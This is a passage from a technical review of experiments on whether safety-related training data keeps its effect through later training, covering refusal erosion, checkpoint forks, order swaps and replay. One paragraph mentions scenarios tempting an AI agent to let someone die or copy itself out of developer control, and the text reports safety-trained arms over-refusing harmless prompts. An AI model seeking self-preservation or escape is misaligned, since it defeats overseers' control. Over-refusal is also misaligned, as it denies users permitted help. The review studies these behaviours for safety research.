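The contrast may arise partly because the knowledge that Harmon and colleagues tested had built up over all of pretraining, while the safety tasks were trained for 100 steps. Another possible reason is that the later training in their study was broader. Among reasoning models, they found that training on code or math alone caused more forgetting than training on a mixture, so a single narrow dataset may be close to the worst case. Larger models generally forgot less, and forgetting did not differ systematically between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

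Some apparent forgetting also came from the answer format. A model specialized in code might answer a question about a US president correctly and then continue with a program, which an automatic grader marks as wrong. Giving such models a few solved examples before the question removed much of the loss. Harmon and colleagues compared safety only between models that had both been through instruction tuning, partly because solved examples would bias a base model's behaviour on such a test. Their reassuring result is therefore little evidence of whether safety training in particular survives.

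### Remembering a text and keeping a behaviour

Most of the measurements above concern how well a model predicts particular documents. A safety team wants to change how the model acts in situations that no document described, and prediction and behavior can change independently.

The OLMo 2 experiment shows how much the usual memory measures leave out. The arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues held back also became more likely, by 0.0421 nats per token relative to the twin, because the model had trained on similar papers. The inserted papers gained only another 0.0232. Nearly two thirds of their gain was therefore general learning about arXiv papers, which the comparison within pairs subtracts. Difference-in-differences also subtracts it if the held-out text comes from the same source. This is correct for studying privacy, since only the remainder is memory of a specific document. But a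 team training on safety text hopes for a change that reaches beyond the documents themselves, and the part these methods discard comes closest to that.

The two also respond differently to repetition. In the same experiment, 32 copies of a paper had about 31 times the effect of one copy. General learning from repeated passes over the same corpus tends to level off much sooner.

Post-training can also leave one intact while it removes the other. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the official OLMo 2 post-training. The average memory effect fell to 70% of its original size after supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 90% after preference optimization, and ended at 89% after reinforcement learning. (The documents that carried it had partly changed: the effects on individual pairs before and after correlated at only 0.32.)

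Trained behaviour has held up less well in at least one similar test. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on data meant to make it less attached to its own survival. They scored it on scenarios that tempt an AI agent to let someone die or to copy itself out of its developer's control. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the improvement without lowering the model's score on graduate-level science questions, so checking only general ability would have missed the loss.

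In their experiments, mixing in harmless answers that the model had written itself preserved both the behaviour and the science score when it was done from the start of safety training. Adding the same kind of data afterwards restored the science score but eroded the behaviour. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that such replay let its very small models learn new text at a high learning rate without the forgetting that the high rate otherwise caused.

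The behaviour also survived later fine-tuning better in models that were first midtrained on synthetic documents than in models that had only the safety fine-tuning. The midtrained models received the documents in addition to the fine-tuning, so they had more total exposure, and their advantage may not be due to earlier exposure.

Recency also affects behaviour. In the base models of Tice and colleagues, documents inserted later had a larger effect, whether they showed AI systems behaving well or badly. Post-training then undid part of the benefit of the late documents about good behaviour. Nobody measured how well those models still predicted the synthetic documents, so it is unclear whether they had forgotten the text or remembered it but no longer acted on it. Scoring each checkpoint on the training documents, on unseen documents of the same kind and on the behaviour would show which happened,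 and the document scores take almost no compute.

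## Forking from one checkpoint and swapping the order

An experimenter can remove many of these mismatches by forking, which means starting every arm from the same saved checkpoint. The arms then share all their earlier training and differ only in later training. If two arms train on the same two corpora in opposite orders, they also match in content and token count.

### The procedure

Let A be the target data, such as safety text, and B a neutral corpus.

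1. Save a checkpoint after $s$ tokens. Along with the parameters, keep the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random state and the position in the data.
2. Make one copy for each arm.
3. Train one arm on $w$ tokens of A and then $w$ tokens of B. Train the other on B first and then A. Use the same learning rate in both windows.
4. Put both arms through identical post-training and test them.

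The identity $s + w + g = N$ still holds when the order is swapped. A starts at $s$ with a gap of $w$ before post-training in one arm, and at $s + w$ with no gap in the other. If the fork comes after 50B tokens and each window is 0.5B, A's start moves by only 1%, while the gap goes from a full window to zero. Such a swap mostly tests recency, and it gives little evidence about whether a young network learns differently from a mature one, because the network is about equally mature in both arms.

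Two copies of one checkpoint diverge even when trained on identical data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe how to edit documents in a stretch of pretraining and rerun that stretch from the checkpoint just before it. They keep the original optimizer state, learning rate and schedule, and leave all other documents in their original order. Reruns of unedited stretches still varied, which they attribute to noise from spreading the computation across many processors. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy on three sets of exam-style questions had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.9 points across three identical reruns. They had picked questions the model had only just learned, so results on a full benchmark would probably vary less. Experimenters should still run each stretch several times, not only the post-training that follows.

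Repeated runs from one checkpoint also share that checkpoint's peculiarities, so three repeats of a swap are evidence about that one checkpoint. *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) adapts two parent models with three data orders each, restoring the weights, optimizer state, random state and data position every time. It counts the six results as repetitions within two parents, not as six independent pretraining runs.

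### An early fork: pronouns in Pythia

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used a fork to test whether pronouns in the training text cause gender bias. For four of their models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they restored the weights and optimizer state from 21B tokens before the end of the 300B-token run. They then repeated the rest of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The original run was the control.

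The edit reduced stereotyped answers at every model size on WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links to which occupation. The largest model's bias reversed direction. Performance on a general word-prediction test barely fell.

They also forked the 1.4-billion-parameter model 63B tokens before the end of training. Both windows run to the end, so the gap is zero in both, but the longer window has three times the dose and starts at a higher learning rate. Pythia's cosine schedule ends at 10% of its peak, and it is at about 19% when the longer window opens and 11% when the shorter one does. Weighted by learning rate, the longer window's dose is nearly four times as large. A difference between the two models therefore can't show that earlier exposure matters. Biderman and colleagues didn't claim that it could, since they were studying the effect of the pronouns, not their timing. To test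 timing, they could have moved the 21B-token window back by 42B tokens and then returned to the original text. This would have kept the dose equal and opened a gap of 42B tokens.

The experiment is also hard to interpret as a test of timing, because the models had already seen the same passages with the original pronouns. They trained for about one and a half passes over a deduplicated corpus of 207B tokens, and the last 63B tokens all fall in the second pass. The experiment therefore measured how well late text overrides earlier text.

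Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the pronoun swap near the start of pretraining, over steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and steps 2,000 to 2,150 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Bias fell again in both models. They tested each model right after the edited stretch, so a pronoun swap can work both early and late when no further training comes before the test. They didn't test whether the early change would have survived the trillions of tokens still to come.

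### Six windows after 49B tokens

Lu and colleagues forked OLMo 2 1B after 49B tokens, about 1% of the way through its main pretraining stage. Six arms each trained on 500M tokens from one source: educational web text, web text from a different filter (DCLM), mathematical web pages, synthetic textbook-style prose, writing about how AI models should behave, or safety text. They then looked at what happens in post-training. The safety text contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. It has only 219M distinct tokens, so the model went through it 2.3 times.

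Every arm then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which teach refusal, and the same preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of answers. The preference data rewards helpfulness, and as a side effect the models refuse harmful requests less often. Lu and colleagues call this drop in refusals refusal erosion. They measured it as the share of harmful requests refused before preference optimization minus the share refused after it, averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest.

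Before preference optimization, the web arm refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety arm 88.2%. The refusal rate then fell by 32.2 points in the web arm and 24.0 in the safety arm. The safety arm started slightly lower, so a higher starting rate can't explain why it ended higher. An arm that skipped the window and went straight to SFT lost 37.8 points. Ordinary web text therefore reduced the drop by 5.6 points, and safety text reduced it by another 8.2.

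The web arm still lost more refusal than the safety arm when Lu and colleagues changed other parts of the recipe. When they replaced preference optimization with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, both arms learned the task equally well, but the web arm lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety arm lost 6.1. With human votes from Chatbot Arena as the preference data, the losses were 9.1 and 6.8 points. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model forked at about 50B tokens, they were 25.3 and 10.5 points.

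It is less clear that the safety content is what matters. The writing about how AI models should behave contains more explicit refusal language than the safety text, yet gave no consistent protection, which is evidence against simple imitation as the explanation. But the synthetic textbook prose, which has nothing to do with safety, protected refusal on two of the three benchmarks. After preference optimization, that arm's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety arm's ($p = 0.59$), though with three seeds the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

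The three seeds cover SFT, preference optimization and evaluation. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs of the windows themselves, so its standard deviations (0.8 points for the web arm, 0.1 for the safety arm) probably leave out the kind of noise that Nadkarni and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate run, in which a single pass over the safety text (219M tokens) produced erosion close to that of the full window. The Pythia result is consistent with this.

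The models are also very weak. After post-training they score about 25% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Their equal capability scores are therefore not much evidence that the arms are equally capable.

### What the protection costs

The safety arm also refuses more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline prompts that resemble dangerous ones, preference optimization reduced refusal by 13.5 points less in the safety arm than in the web arm. This gap was no larger on any of the harmful sets in the same rerun, where it ranged from 3.1 to 13.2 points. Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a broad shift towards refusing, not better judgement about harm. Scores from a separate classifier that rates whether answers are harmful differed at most weakly between the two arms.

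This affects one of their robustness checks, which compared two ways of detecting refusals. They reported an average protection of 9.3 points with their main method, which searches for phrases like "I cannot", and 8.2 with a trained classifier. The average covers five benchmarks, including OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing is the wrong answer. Without it, the figures are 8.3 and 7.1. The two methods still agree, but a developer should not count refusals of harmless prompts as a benefit.

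The safety arm also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests. This loss was already present after SFT, so it comes from the window rather than preference optimization. In the Pythia model, the two arms refused harmless prompts about equally often (37.7% and 37.8%), so the over-refusal may not be inevitable.

### The swap

Comparing the six arms doesn't test the effect of order, because each was trained on different text. To test it, Lu and colleagues trained two more arms from the same checkpoint on 500M tokens of safety text and 500M tokens of DCLM web text, in opposite orders. The table lists them alongside the arms with one window or none.

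| Refusal lost in preference optimization (points) | No window | Web only | Safety only | Safety, then DCLM | DCLM, then safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 35.9 | 20.9 |

The arm with safety text last lost 15 points less on average than the arm with safety text first. On AdvBench and XSTest, the arm with safety text first lost about as much as the arm trained only on web text, and on BeaverTails it lost more. Lu and colleagues report only the erosion for the two swap arms, so we can't tell which one refused more at the end. To finish ahead, though, the arm with safety text first would have had to start more than 15 points higher on average, which is unlikely.

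The swap holds content, total tokens and concentration fixed. The two arms still differ in the gap, which is 500M tokens in one and zero in the other, and possibly in the learning rate.

Lu and colleagues list a single learning rate for the windows, $7.45\times10^{-5}$, and no schedule. They write the swap as two applications of the same training procedure, so the safety text was probably trained at the same rate in both positions. If the rate did decay across the two windows, the second text would have produced smaller updates, which would have favored the arm with safety text first. That arm still lost more refusal, so an ordinary decaying schedule can't explain the result.

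The weights $c_i$ from the optimizer's arithmetic can't explain it either. At OLMo's own batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, a window is about 240 steps. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, that many steps at this learning rate shrink earlier updates by about 0.2%. Lu and colleagues don't give their batch size, but even with batches thirty times smaller the figure would be only 5%. By this measure, the safety text keeps nearly its full weight in the average when it comes first, but its protective effect is gone, so the updates from the web text must have counteracted it.

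The paper also doesn't state whether the forks restored the optimizer state. This matters little for the comparison, because every arm would have started with the same disadvantage. However, a fresh optimizer could make the first updates of a 240-step window unusual.

The windows probably ran at a much lower learning rate than the model's earlier training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists peak rates of $3\times10^{-4}$ to $9\times10^{-4}$ for the larger OLMo 2 models, on a cosine schedule that has barely lowered the rate after 49B tokens. It doesn't cover the 1-billion-parameter model, but if that model's peak was in the same range, the windows ran at a quarter of the earlier rate or less. A sudden drop in the learning rate usually stabilizes a model, which may be why even the web window reduced erosion.

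### Shrinking the dose in two ways

Lu and colleagues also tested how much safety text it takes to produce the effect. In one test they forked later but kept the 500M-token window, and in the other they shortened the window but kept the fork at 49B tokens. Protection is the refusal lost by the web arm minus the refusal lost by the safety arm.

| Fork | Window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection (points) |
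|---|---|---|---|
| 49B | 500M | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504B | 500M | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4,001B | 500M | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |
| 49B | 50M | 0.102% | clearly present |
| 49B | 5M | 0.010% | near zero |

(The 9.1 differs from the 8.2 above because this test includes prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

They conclude that protection depends on the relative dose, meaning the size of the window compared with all the training before it. In both tests, protection fades as the relative dose falls. But the two tests change different things, and each result has a simpler explanation.

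Shortening the window at a fixed fork reduces the number of tokens the model trains on. At OLMo's batch size, 5M tokens are two or three steps, so any effect would be surprising, whatever the model had trained on before. The single pass through 219M tokens gave most of the protection of the full 500M, which suggests that the curve flattens somewhere below 500M.

Forking later keeps the absolute dose the same but changes the model. At the 4,001B fork, the end of OLMo 2 1B's main pretraining stage, the web arm still refused 85% of the harmful requests after preference optimization, averaged over the three benchmarks. It therefore lost at most 15 points, compared with 32 at the early fork. The safety text had much less erosion to prevent, so protection would shrink even if the text worked as well as before. The middle point is also uncertain, because its value of 3.0 points has a standard deviation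 of 4.5 across seeds.

The ratio of the window's learning rate to the model's own may also differ between forks. If the model's own rate followed a cosine like that of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it had fallen to about a fifth of its peak by 4 trillion tokens. A window rate far below the model's own rate at the first fork would then have been close to it at the last.

The forks may not all come from the same training run. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a set of closely spaced checkpoints from a later rerun of the model's first 37,000 steps. Ai2 says the rerun is not identical to the original run. In this stretch, the two runs share checkpoints only at 21B, 42B and 63B tokens, so the 49B fork probably comes from the rerun and the later forks from the original. Any resulting difference is likely small.

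Another explanation is that the plasticity window proposed by Liu and colleagues has closed by the later forks. If so, a larger dose of safety text at the 4,001B fork would not restore the protection, whereas a dose of 1% would restore it if the effect depends on relative dose. A 1% dose is about 40B tokens, or more than 180 passes through the existing safety corpus, so running the experiment would first require a much larger corpus.

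### Recency or lasting path dependence

In one sense the swap clearly shows path dependence. Two models saw the same text in different orders and then went through identical post-training, but they responded to that post-training very differently. Some effect of the order survived SFT, since the order changed how much refusal the next stage removed.

But in the swap, one window of web text, about 1% of what the model had already read, was enough to remove the protection. This looks like a strong recency effect that post-training does not erase.

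That failure is not very impressive, because post-training makes small updates. Lu and colleagues ran 469 steps of preference optimization at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. If the rates were constant, the cumulative learning rate of those steps would be about 1% of that of a single window at OLMo's batch size. SFT, at $2\times10^{-5}$, adds more, but the later stages as a whole may disturb the model much less than another 500M tokens of pretraining would. The effect could be real and useful to a developer who puts safety text at the very end, and still vanish if more pretraining follows. Their finding that safety text must come last directly supports the usefulness of putting it at the end. Testing whether the effect vanishes would require giving both arms identical further pretraining.

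Some traces of data order last through long stretches of pretraining. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's predictions still reflect the order of an ancestor model's training data. For a Pythia checkpoint from step 70,000, the order was still detectable after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value around $10^{-66}$. The test used 40,000 text samples, enough that a tiny effect can give a tiny p-value. It also concerns the probabilities the model assigns to passages, and a trace there doesn't necessarily change how the model acts.

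Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report that the data a model trains on first has a lasting effect on its performance. They trained models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters in two halves. The first half was English text in one arm and code, mathematics, German or Finnish in the others. The second half was the same mostly English text in every arm, and they did not reset the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. At all three sizes, the models that did not begin with English ended with a clearly higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias, meaning that early data takes up capacity that is then hard to reuse in a small model.

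Recency can't explain this result, because all the models finished training on the same text and the differences came half a run earlier. The amount of English could explain it, since the English-first models saw roughly twice as much as the others. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for the loss to largely converge, so the extra English should no longer have mattered much. That is a strong assumption for language models, which usually keep improving with more text, and even a small remaining benefit would favor the English-first models.

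Lu and colleagues' swap matched the content of the two arms but not the training after the safety text, while Harwani and Zheng matched the later training but not the content. With two phases, an experimenter can't match both, because two arms with the same second phase and the same total content must also have the same first phase. Matching both takes at least three phases, two that swap places followed by a third that both arms share.

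## Giving every arm the same later training

An experimenter can add that third phase as a common tail, which is further training that every arm goes through after its window and before the test. Every arm gets the same documents in the same order at the same learning rates. An advantage that exists only because the target data is fresh then has time to fade, while a lasting effect of order should remain.

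In Lu and colleagues' swap, the gaps before post-training were 500M tokens and zero. If both arms had then trained on the same 5B tokens of web text, the gaps would have been 5.5B and 5B tokens, and recency could hardly have caused a difference between the arms.

### What a tail does to the gap

Ending every arm with the same tail of $L$ tokens adds $L$ to every gap. The difference between two gaps stays the same, but their ratio, $(g_1+L)/(g_2+L)$, moves towards 1. In the two 100B-token runs, the gaps are 89B and 9B tokens. A 50B tail turns them into 139B and 59B, so the ratio falls from about 10 to 2.4. The tail would have to be about 790B tokens, nearly eight times the length of the original run, to bring the gaps within 10% of each other. For a swap of two 500M-token windows, a 5B tail is enough. Tails therefore work best when the windows are close together, but those comparisons are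 also the least useful for testing whether a network's maturity matters.

The later training also has to change the parameters. If the learning rate has already decayed to zero, further tokens cannot erase any recency effect, so the experimenter must keep the rate up or raise it again, in the same way for every arm.

Whether a tail equalizes the scores depends on how the model forgets. In the weighted average from the learning-rate section, later training multiplies every earlier update by the same factor. The late text would therefore still have nearly six times the weight of the early text after any tail, although both weights would approach zero. A tail is more useful if part of the effect is permanent, as the Pythia results suggest, since the fading there levelled off after about 25,000 steps.

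Suppose that part of each arm's effect on a safety score halves every 10B tokens and the rest lasts. In this invented example, the early arm starts the shared later training with 2 points that fade and 3 that last, and the late arm starts it with 8 that fade and 1 that lasts.

| Tail length | Early arm | Late arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 10B | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 20B | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 50B | 3.1 | 1.3 |

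The late arm leads at first, but the early arm leads from about 20B tokens on. If neither arm's effect had a lasting part, the late arm's effect would stay four times as large at every tail length, and its lead would shrink towards zero without reversing. A reversal during the tail is therefore evidence that the arms differ in how durable their learning is, as well as how recent it is.

### Washout in crossover trials

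Medical researchers have the same problem in crossover trials, where each patient gets two treatments in a random order. If a placebo follows an active drug, the drug's effect can partly carry over and make the placebo look effective, as *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains. The standard remedy is a washout period without treatment between the two, and researchers can base its length on the drug's half-life.

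A patient's body clears a drug by itself, but a model's parameters change only when it trains, so the tail is also a treatment and its content matters. The closest medical equivalent is the "active washout" described in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, in which patients switch to the next treatment at once but measurement starts only when the effect of the previous one has disappeared.

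In a drug trial, the washout is there to remove carryover, but a test of path dependence is meant to detect carryover that survives the washout. *Best Practices for Microbiome Study Design in Companion Animal Research* warns against crossover designs for treatments such as vaccination and surgery, because they alter the animal permanently. If early safety text worked like a vaccine, no amount of shared later training would remove its effect, which is the result a believer in path dependence hopes to see.

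Nobody knows in advance how quickly a trained behaviour will fade. Clinicians who ignore the first measurements after switching a patient's treatment rely on assumptions about carryover length that *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* calls untestable. Model trainers are better off because they can test saved checkpoints from many points in the shared later training without disturbing the run. If the difference between the arms is still shrinking at the last test, the later training was too short.

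Researchers have therefore extended the later training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short stage of synthetic data before ordinary pretraining. Earlier studies typically stopped after about 2B tokens of ordinary pretraining, so the gains they reported might have been short-lived. The new experiments continued for 21B tokens and, with 3-billion-parameter models, for 100B. As the title indicates, the benefit survived, though not as a head start in grammar.

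Later training that is long enough for one kind of text may be too short for another. After post-training their two OLMo 2 models, Banaei and colleagues also measured how well a test could still pick out the inserted documents. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the end of preference optimization, the score had fallen from 0.962 to 0.752 for StackExchange posts but risen from 0.718 to 0.744 for arXiv papers.

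### A ranking that reverses after later training

The clearest experiment with a common tail comes from an undergraduate thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Feng (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages:

1. Pretraining on general web text, about 10B tokens for the smaller model, with some share of a target corpus mixed in.
2. Post-training on the target corpus alone.
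3. Fine-tuning on a different domain, which stands for a user who adapts the released model. This is the common tail.

The two main experiments used a target corpus of 30M, 150M or 300M tokens of music text and a tail of 200M tokens of chemistry text. The share of the music corpus that went into pretraining was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Feng measured the loss on held-out music text after post-training and again after the tail. The two experiments differ in their post-training.

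| | Post-training to convergence | One pass in total |
|---|---|---|
| Music text in post-training | the whole corpus, repeated until the held-out loss stops improving | only the part left over from pretraining, once |
| Total dose | grows with the share mixed into pretraining | the same in every arm |
| Music loss after post-training, as the share rises | nearly unchanged | gets worse |
| Music loss after the chemistry tail, as the share rises | gets better | gets better |

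In the first experiment, models that looked equally good after post-training differed in how much they retained. That could still be a dose effect, since a model with early exposure had seen up to one more pass of the corpus. The second experiment rules out this explanation. Moving music text from post-training into pretraining worsened the score right after post-training but improved the score after the chemistry text. A developer who tested only right after post-training would have concluded that all the music text should go into post-training, whereas the later scores support moving music text into pretraining.

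Recency explains the first of these scores well, because the model that saw all its music text last did best. It can't explain the second, because fading alone would have narrowed the late arm's lead, as in the invented example without lasting parts, but would not have put the early arm ahead.

Similar reversals occur elsewhere. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that repeating a small set of reasoning examples many times can beat a single pass over far more data when the model is tested right after training. It also cites a study in which extra passes improved results measured right after fine-tuning but worsened them after later reinforcement learning on the same skill.

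#### Where the best split lies

In Feng's figure, the two scores are best at opposite extremes. The loss right after post-training is lowest when none of the target data is mixed into pretraining. The loss after the tail falls consistently as the share mixed into pretraining rises, at all three corpus sizes, so it is lowest when all the target data is in pretraining. Feng concludes that the optimum lies between these extremes, but that is true only for a developer who cares about both scores, and the best split then depends on how much weight each one gets. The thesis also has a more careful wording, that retention is best at "a positive mixture fraction", which is correct because a share of 1 is positive.

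An earlier progress report, Feng's *Resistance to Forgetting*, reached a different result using the same one-pass design with general web text as the third stage. A share of 0.5 was typically best right after post-training, while a share of 1 gave poorer specialization but strong resistance to forgetting. The different third stage can't explain the disagreement, because the post-training score is measured before that stage. Other settings may have changed between the two versions. Whatever the cause, these experiments don't give developers a reliable value for the best split.

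#### What the one-pass experiment leaves unequal

The arms match in dose, distinct documents and total tokens. Four other things still move with the share:

- **Concentration.** In post-training, all the text is music. In pretraining, even the whole 300M-token corpus makes up only about 3% of the mix, and the 30M-token one about 0.3%.
- **Learning rate.** Post-training has its own warm-up and cosine decay, so the late text meets a fresh schedule. The early text meets whatever rate pretraining has reached.
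- **The post-training stage itself.** It shrinks as the share rises. At a share of 1, there is no music left for it, and the model goes straight from pretraining to chemistry.
- **The gap.** With the 300M-token corpus, the average music token comes about 5.2B tokens before the final test if all of it is in pretraining, and about 0.35B before if all of it is in post-training. Without the tail, those figures would be 5B and 0.15B.

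The remaining difference in gap favors the late arm, which makes the early arm's win after the tail more impressive. Concentration is a more serious alternative explanation, because what a model learns from diluted music text might last longer wherever that text comes in training, and the experiment has no arm with diluted music text late in pretraining. The tail is also only about 2% as long as pretraining, so the result applies to a round of fine-tuning, not to trillions of further tokens.

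Feng then tested whether the advantage depends on the settings. For four combinations of target data and tail, Feng trained 135-million-parameter models with many post-training settings and several learning rates in the tail, similar to the sweeps Watts and colleagues used to compare checkpoints. In all four, models with early exposure kept more of the target data at the same loss on the new domain, but they had also seen more of the target data. At 1 billion parameters, the advantage held for music text. It was not noticeable for FLAN, a set of instruction-following examples, though early exposure still protected the model's general abilities.

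Most of the target data was music text or instructions. Early exposure also helped in an extra check on Tülu 3's post-training data, which includes some safety examples among chat, math and code. But that check measured the average loss over the whole mixture. These results don't show how long a model keeps refusing harmful requests.

A further check used an existing 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose exposure was already fixed. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the model forgot less of the post-training examples it had already found easy before post-training. Among examples it handled equally well after post-training, performance fell about a quarter as much on the initially familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. This fits the idea that early familiarity protects against forgetting, but familiar examples could also be easier to retain for other reasons.

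### Why early exposure might last

Feng's theoretical account uses a network simple enough to solve, the product of two weight matrices, trained on three regression tasks in turn. In each task, the network learns to reproduce a linear map, which breaks down into separate directions, or features, each with a strength. Some features have the same strength in every task, like general knowledge of a language. Inconsistent features also appear in every task but need a different strength in the target task. Specialized features matter only for the target data, and neither the pretraining text nor the later fine-tuning data activates them.

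Networks of this kind learn the strongest features first. Ordinary pretraining never activates the specialized features, so the network doesn't learn them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is target data, a specialized feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta$ is large, even a small $\alpha$ is enough for the network to learn the feature.

During post-training, the strength $\sigma$ of each feature moves towards the value $\sigma_*$ that the target task needs. Leaving out a regularization term, one step is

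$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - 2\eta\,\sigma\,(\sigma^2 - \sigma_*^2).$$

The change is proportional to $\sigma$, so a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. The network without early exposure can therefore fit the target data only by shifting the inconsistent features. Later fine-tuning on another domain shifts them back, which erases the gains from post-training. The network with early exposure stores the target skill in the specialized features, where the later data produces no gradient, so later fine-tuning doesn't erase any of it.

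The argument assumes that the specialized features are exactly zero after pretraining and that domains don't overlap. A real feature would be tiny instead of zero, and by the formula a tiny $\sigma$ grows exponentially at first, so with enough post-training the late arm would learn the specialized features too. Chemistry and music texts also share plenty of English, so later training would disturb some of the specialized features. Feng describes the account as an illustration of a mechanism, not a proof about modern language models.

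The second idealization may matter a lot for safety text. Later training on helpfulness, like the preference optimization in Lu and colleagues' experiments, directly affects whether the model refuses, so it very likely changes the features behind refusal.

### Repeating the fine-tuning data during pretraining

Baek and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested heavier early exposure. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200B tokens, of which 0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% came from a specialized corpus of about 300M tokens on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, a model went through its corpus about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same corpus until its held-out loss stopped falling, using several learning rates and warm-up lengths.

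| | Music | Proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in held-out loss after fine-tuning | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | 1.75× | 1.56× | 1.40× |
| Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |

The models with early exposure also forgot less general text during fine-tuning. They started closer to the target and needed smaller changes, as in Feng's theory. Their accuracy was up to 6 points higher on multiple-choice versions of math problems.

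Every arm here finishes on the same target data, so recency is about equal by design. The mixed arms train on that data far more often, with up to 33 passes on top of the few in fine-tuning. The comparison is still fairer than this gap suggests, because the plain arm could repeat the corpus for as long as that helped. Its held-out loss began to rise after roughly five passes, so more repeats in fine-tuning would have made it worse. Early exposure probably helps because a model can train on a small corpus many more times without overfitting when general text surrounds it.

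Feng found almost no difference right after post-training to convergence, whereas Baek and colleagues found gains at that point. These results are compatible because Feng mixed in at most one pass of the corpus, and a 2% gain would barely show on a plot that spans losses from 1.4 to 2.2. Both found that early and late exposure together beat late exposure alone. Baek and colleagues had no further stage after fine-tuning, so they couldn't test whether early exposure made the skill more durable.

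The paper also reports something close to a true stage-order comparison, in which adding music later worked better. The researchers had only 30M tokens of music text. They took the plain model at 180B tokens and mixed 1% music into the last 20B. After fine-tuning, this model improved more than the models that had music from the start. It and the arm with 0.1% music throughout each trained on 0.2B music tokens, about seven passes through the corpus, and had the same total training length. Their learning rates also nearly matched, because the cosine schedule was meant for 2 trillion tokens and the rate had fallen by only about 2% when the runs stopped at 200B.

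Baek and colleagues attribute the late arm's win to overfitting in the arms that started early. That explains its win over the arms with 1% or more, which saw the small corpus at least 67 times. It doesn't explain why the late arm also beat the 0.1% arm, which made the same seven passes. Those two arms differ in timing and, by a factor of ten, in concentration. With 3M tokens, even the late window led to overfitting. The abstract's advice to add domain data "as early in training as possible" therefore holds for the 300M-token corpora but not for smaller ones, and safety corpora vary just as widely in size.

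### Mixing general data back in

Developers often mix general text into a specialized stage, usually to stop the model from forgetting its general abilities. This is called replay. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve the specialized skill too. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4B tokens in total, with only 4M distinct tokens of target data (math, code or instructions), and varied how much web text they mixed into the last stage. The web text repeated no documents. They shortened the first stage to keep the total number of steps constant.

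Each gain is reported as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much target data the recipe without replay would need to reach the same loss.

| | Math | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in a separate fine-tuning stage | 1.49× | 1.09× | 1.87× |
| Replay in the last stage of a single learning-rate schedule | 1.85× | 1.53× | 2.06× |
| The same, with the option of moving some target data into the first stage | 2.49× | 1.53× | 4.80× |

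The first row has a different baseline from the other two. Replay helped most when the first stage contained no target data. When three quarters of the code data came early, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Replay and early placement seem to have partly the same effect, since both surround the target data with general text.

This complicates the claim that early exposure has an effect that late exposure can't reproduce. Baek and colleagues tried 10% and 20% replay in fine-tuning and found that the model without early exposure still did clearly worse than the model with it. They take this as a sign that timing itself matters. But at 20% replay, 80% of the tokens are still target data, compared with at most 10% in their mixed pretraining. A late stage with 90% or more general text would better test whether dilution or earliness is responsible. Kotha and Liang used up to 87.5% replay.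 For code, late exposure with replay matched the best schedule they found, so early exposure added nothing. For math and instructions, changing only the last stage achieved 67% and 46% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. These tests came right after training, without a tail, and Feng's results suggest that a later test could rank the schedules differently.

Replay also changes quantities that a stage-order comparison should match. If a fraction $\rho$ of the window is general text, a dose $D$ needs a window of $D/(1-\rho)$ tokens. At 75% replay, the window is four times as long as without replay, and the concentration is a quarter as high. Adding replay to the late arm alone, to protect its general abilities, therefore changes its concentration and may change how durable its learning is.

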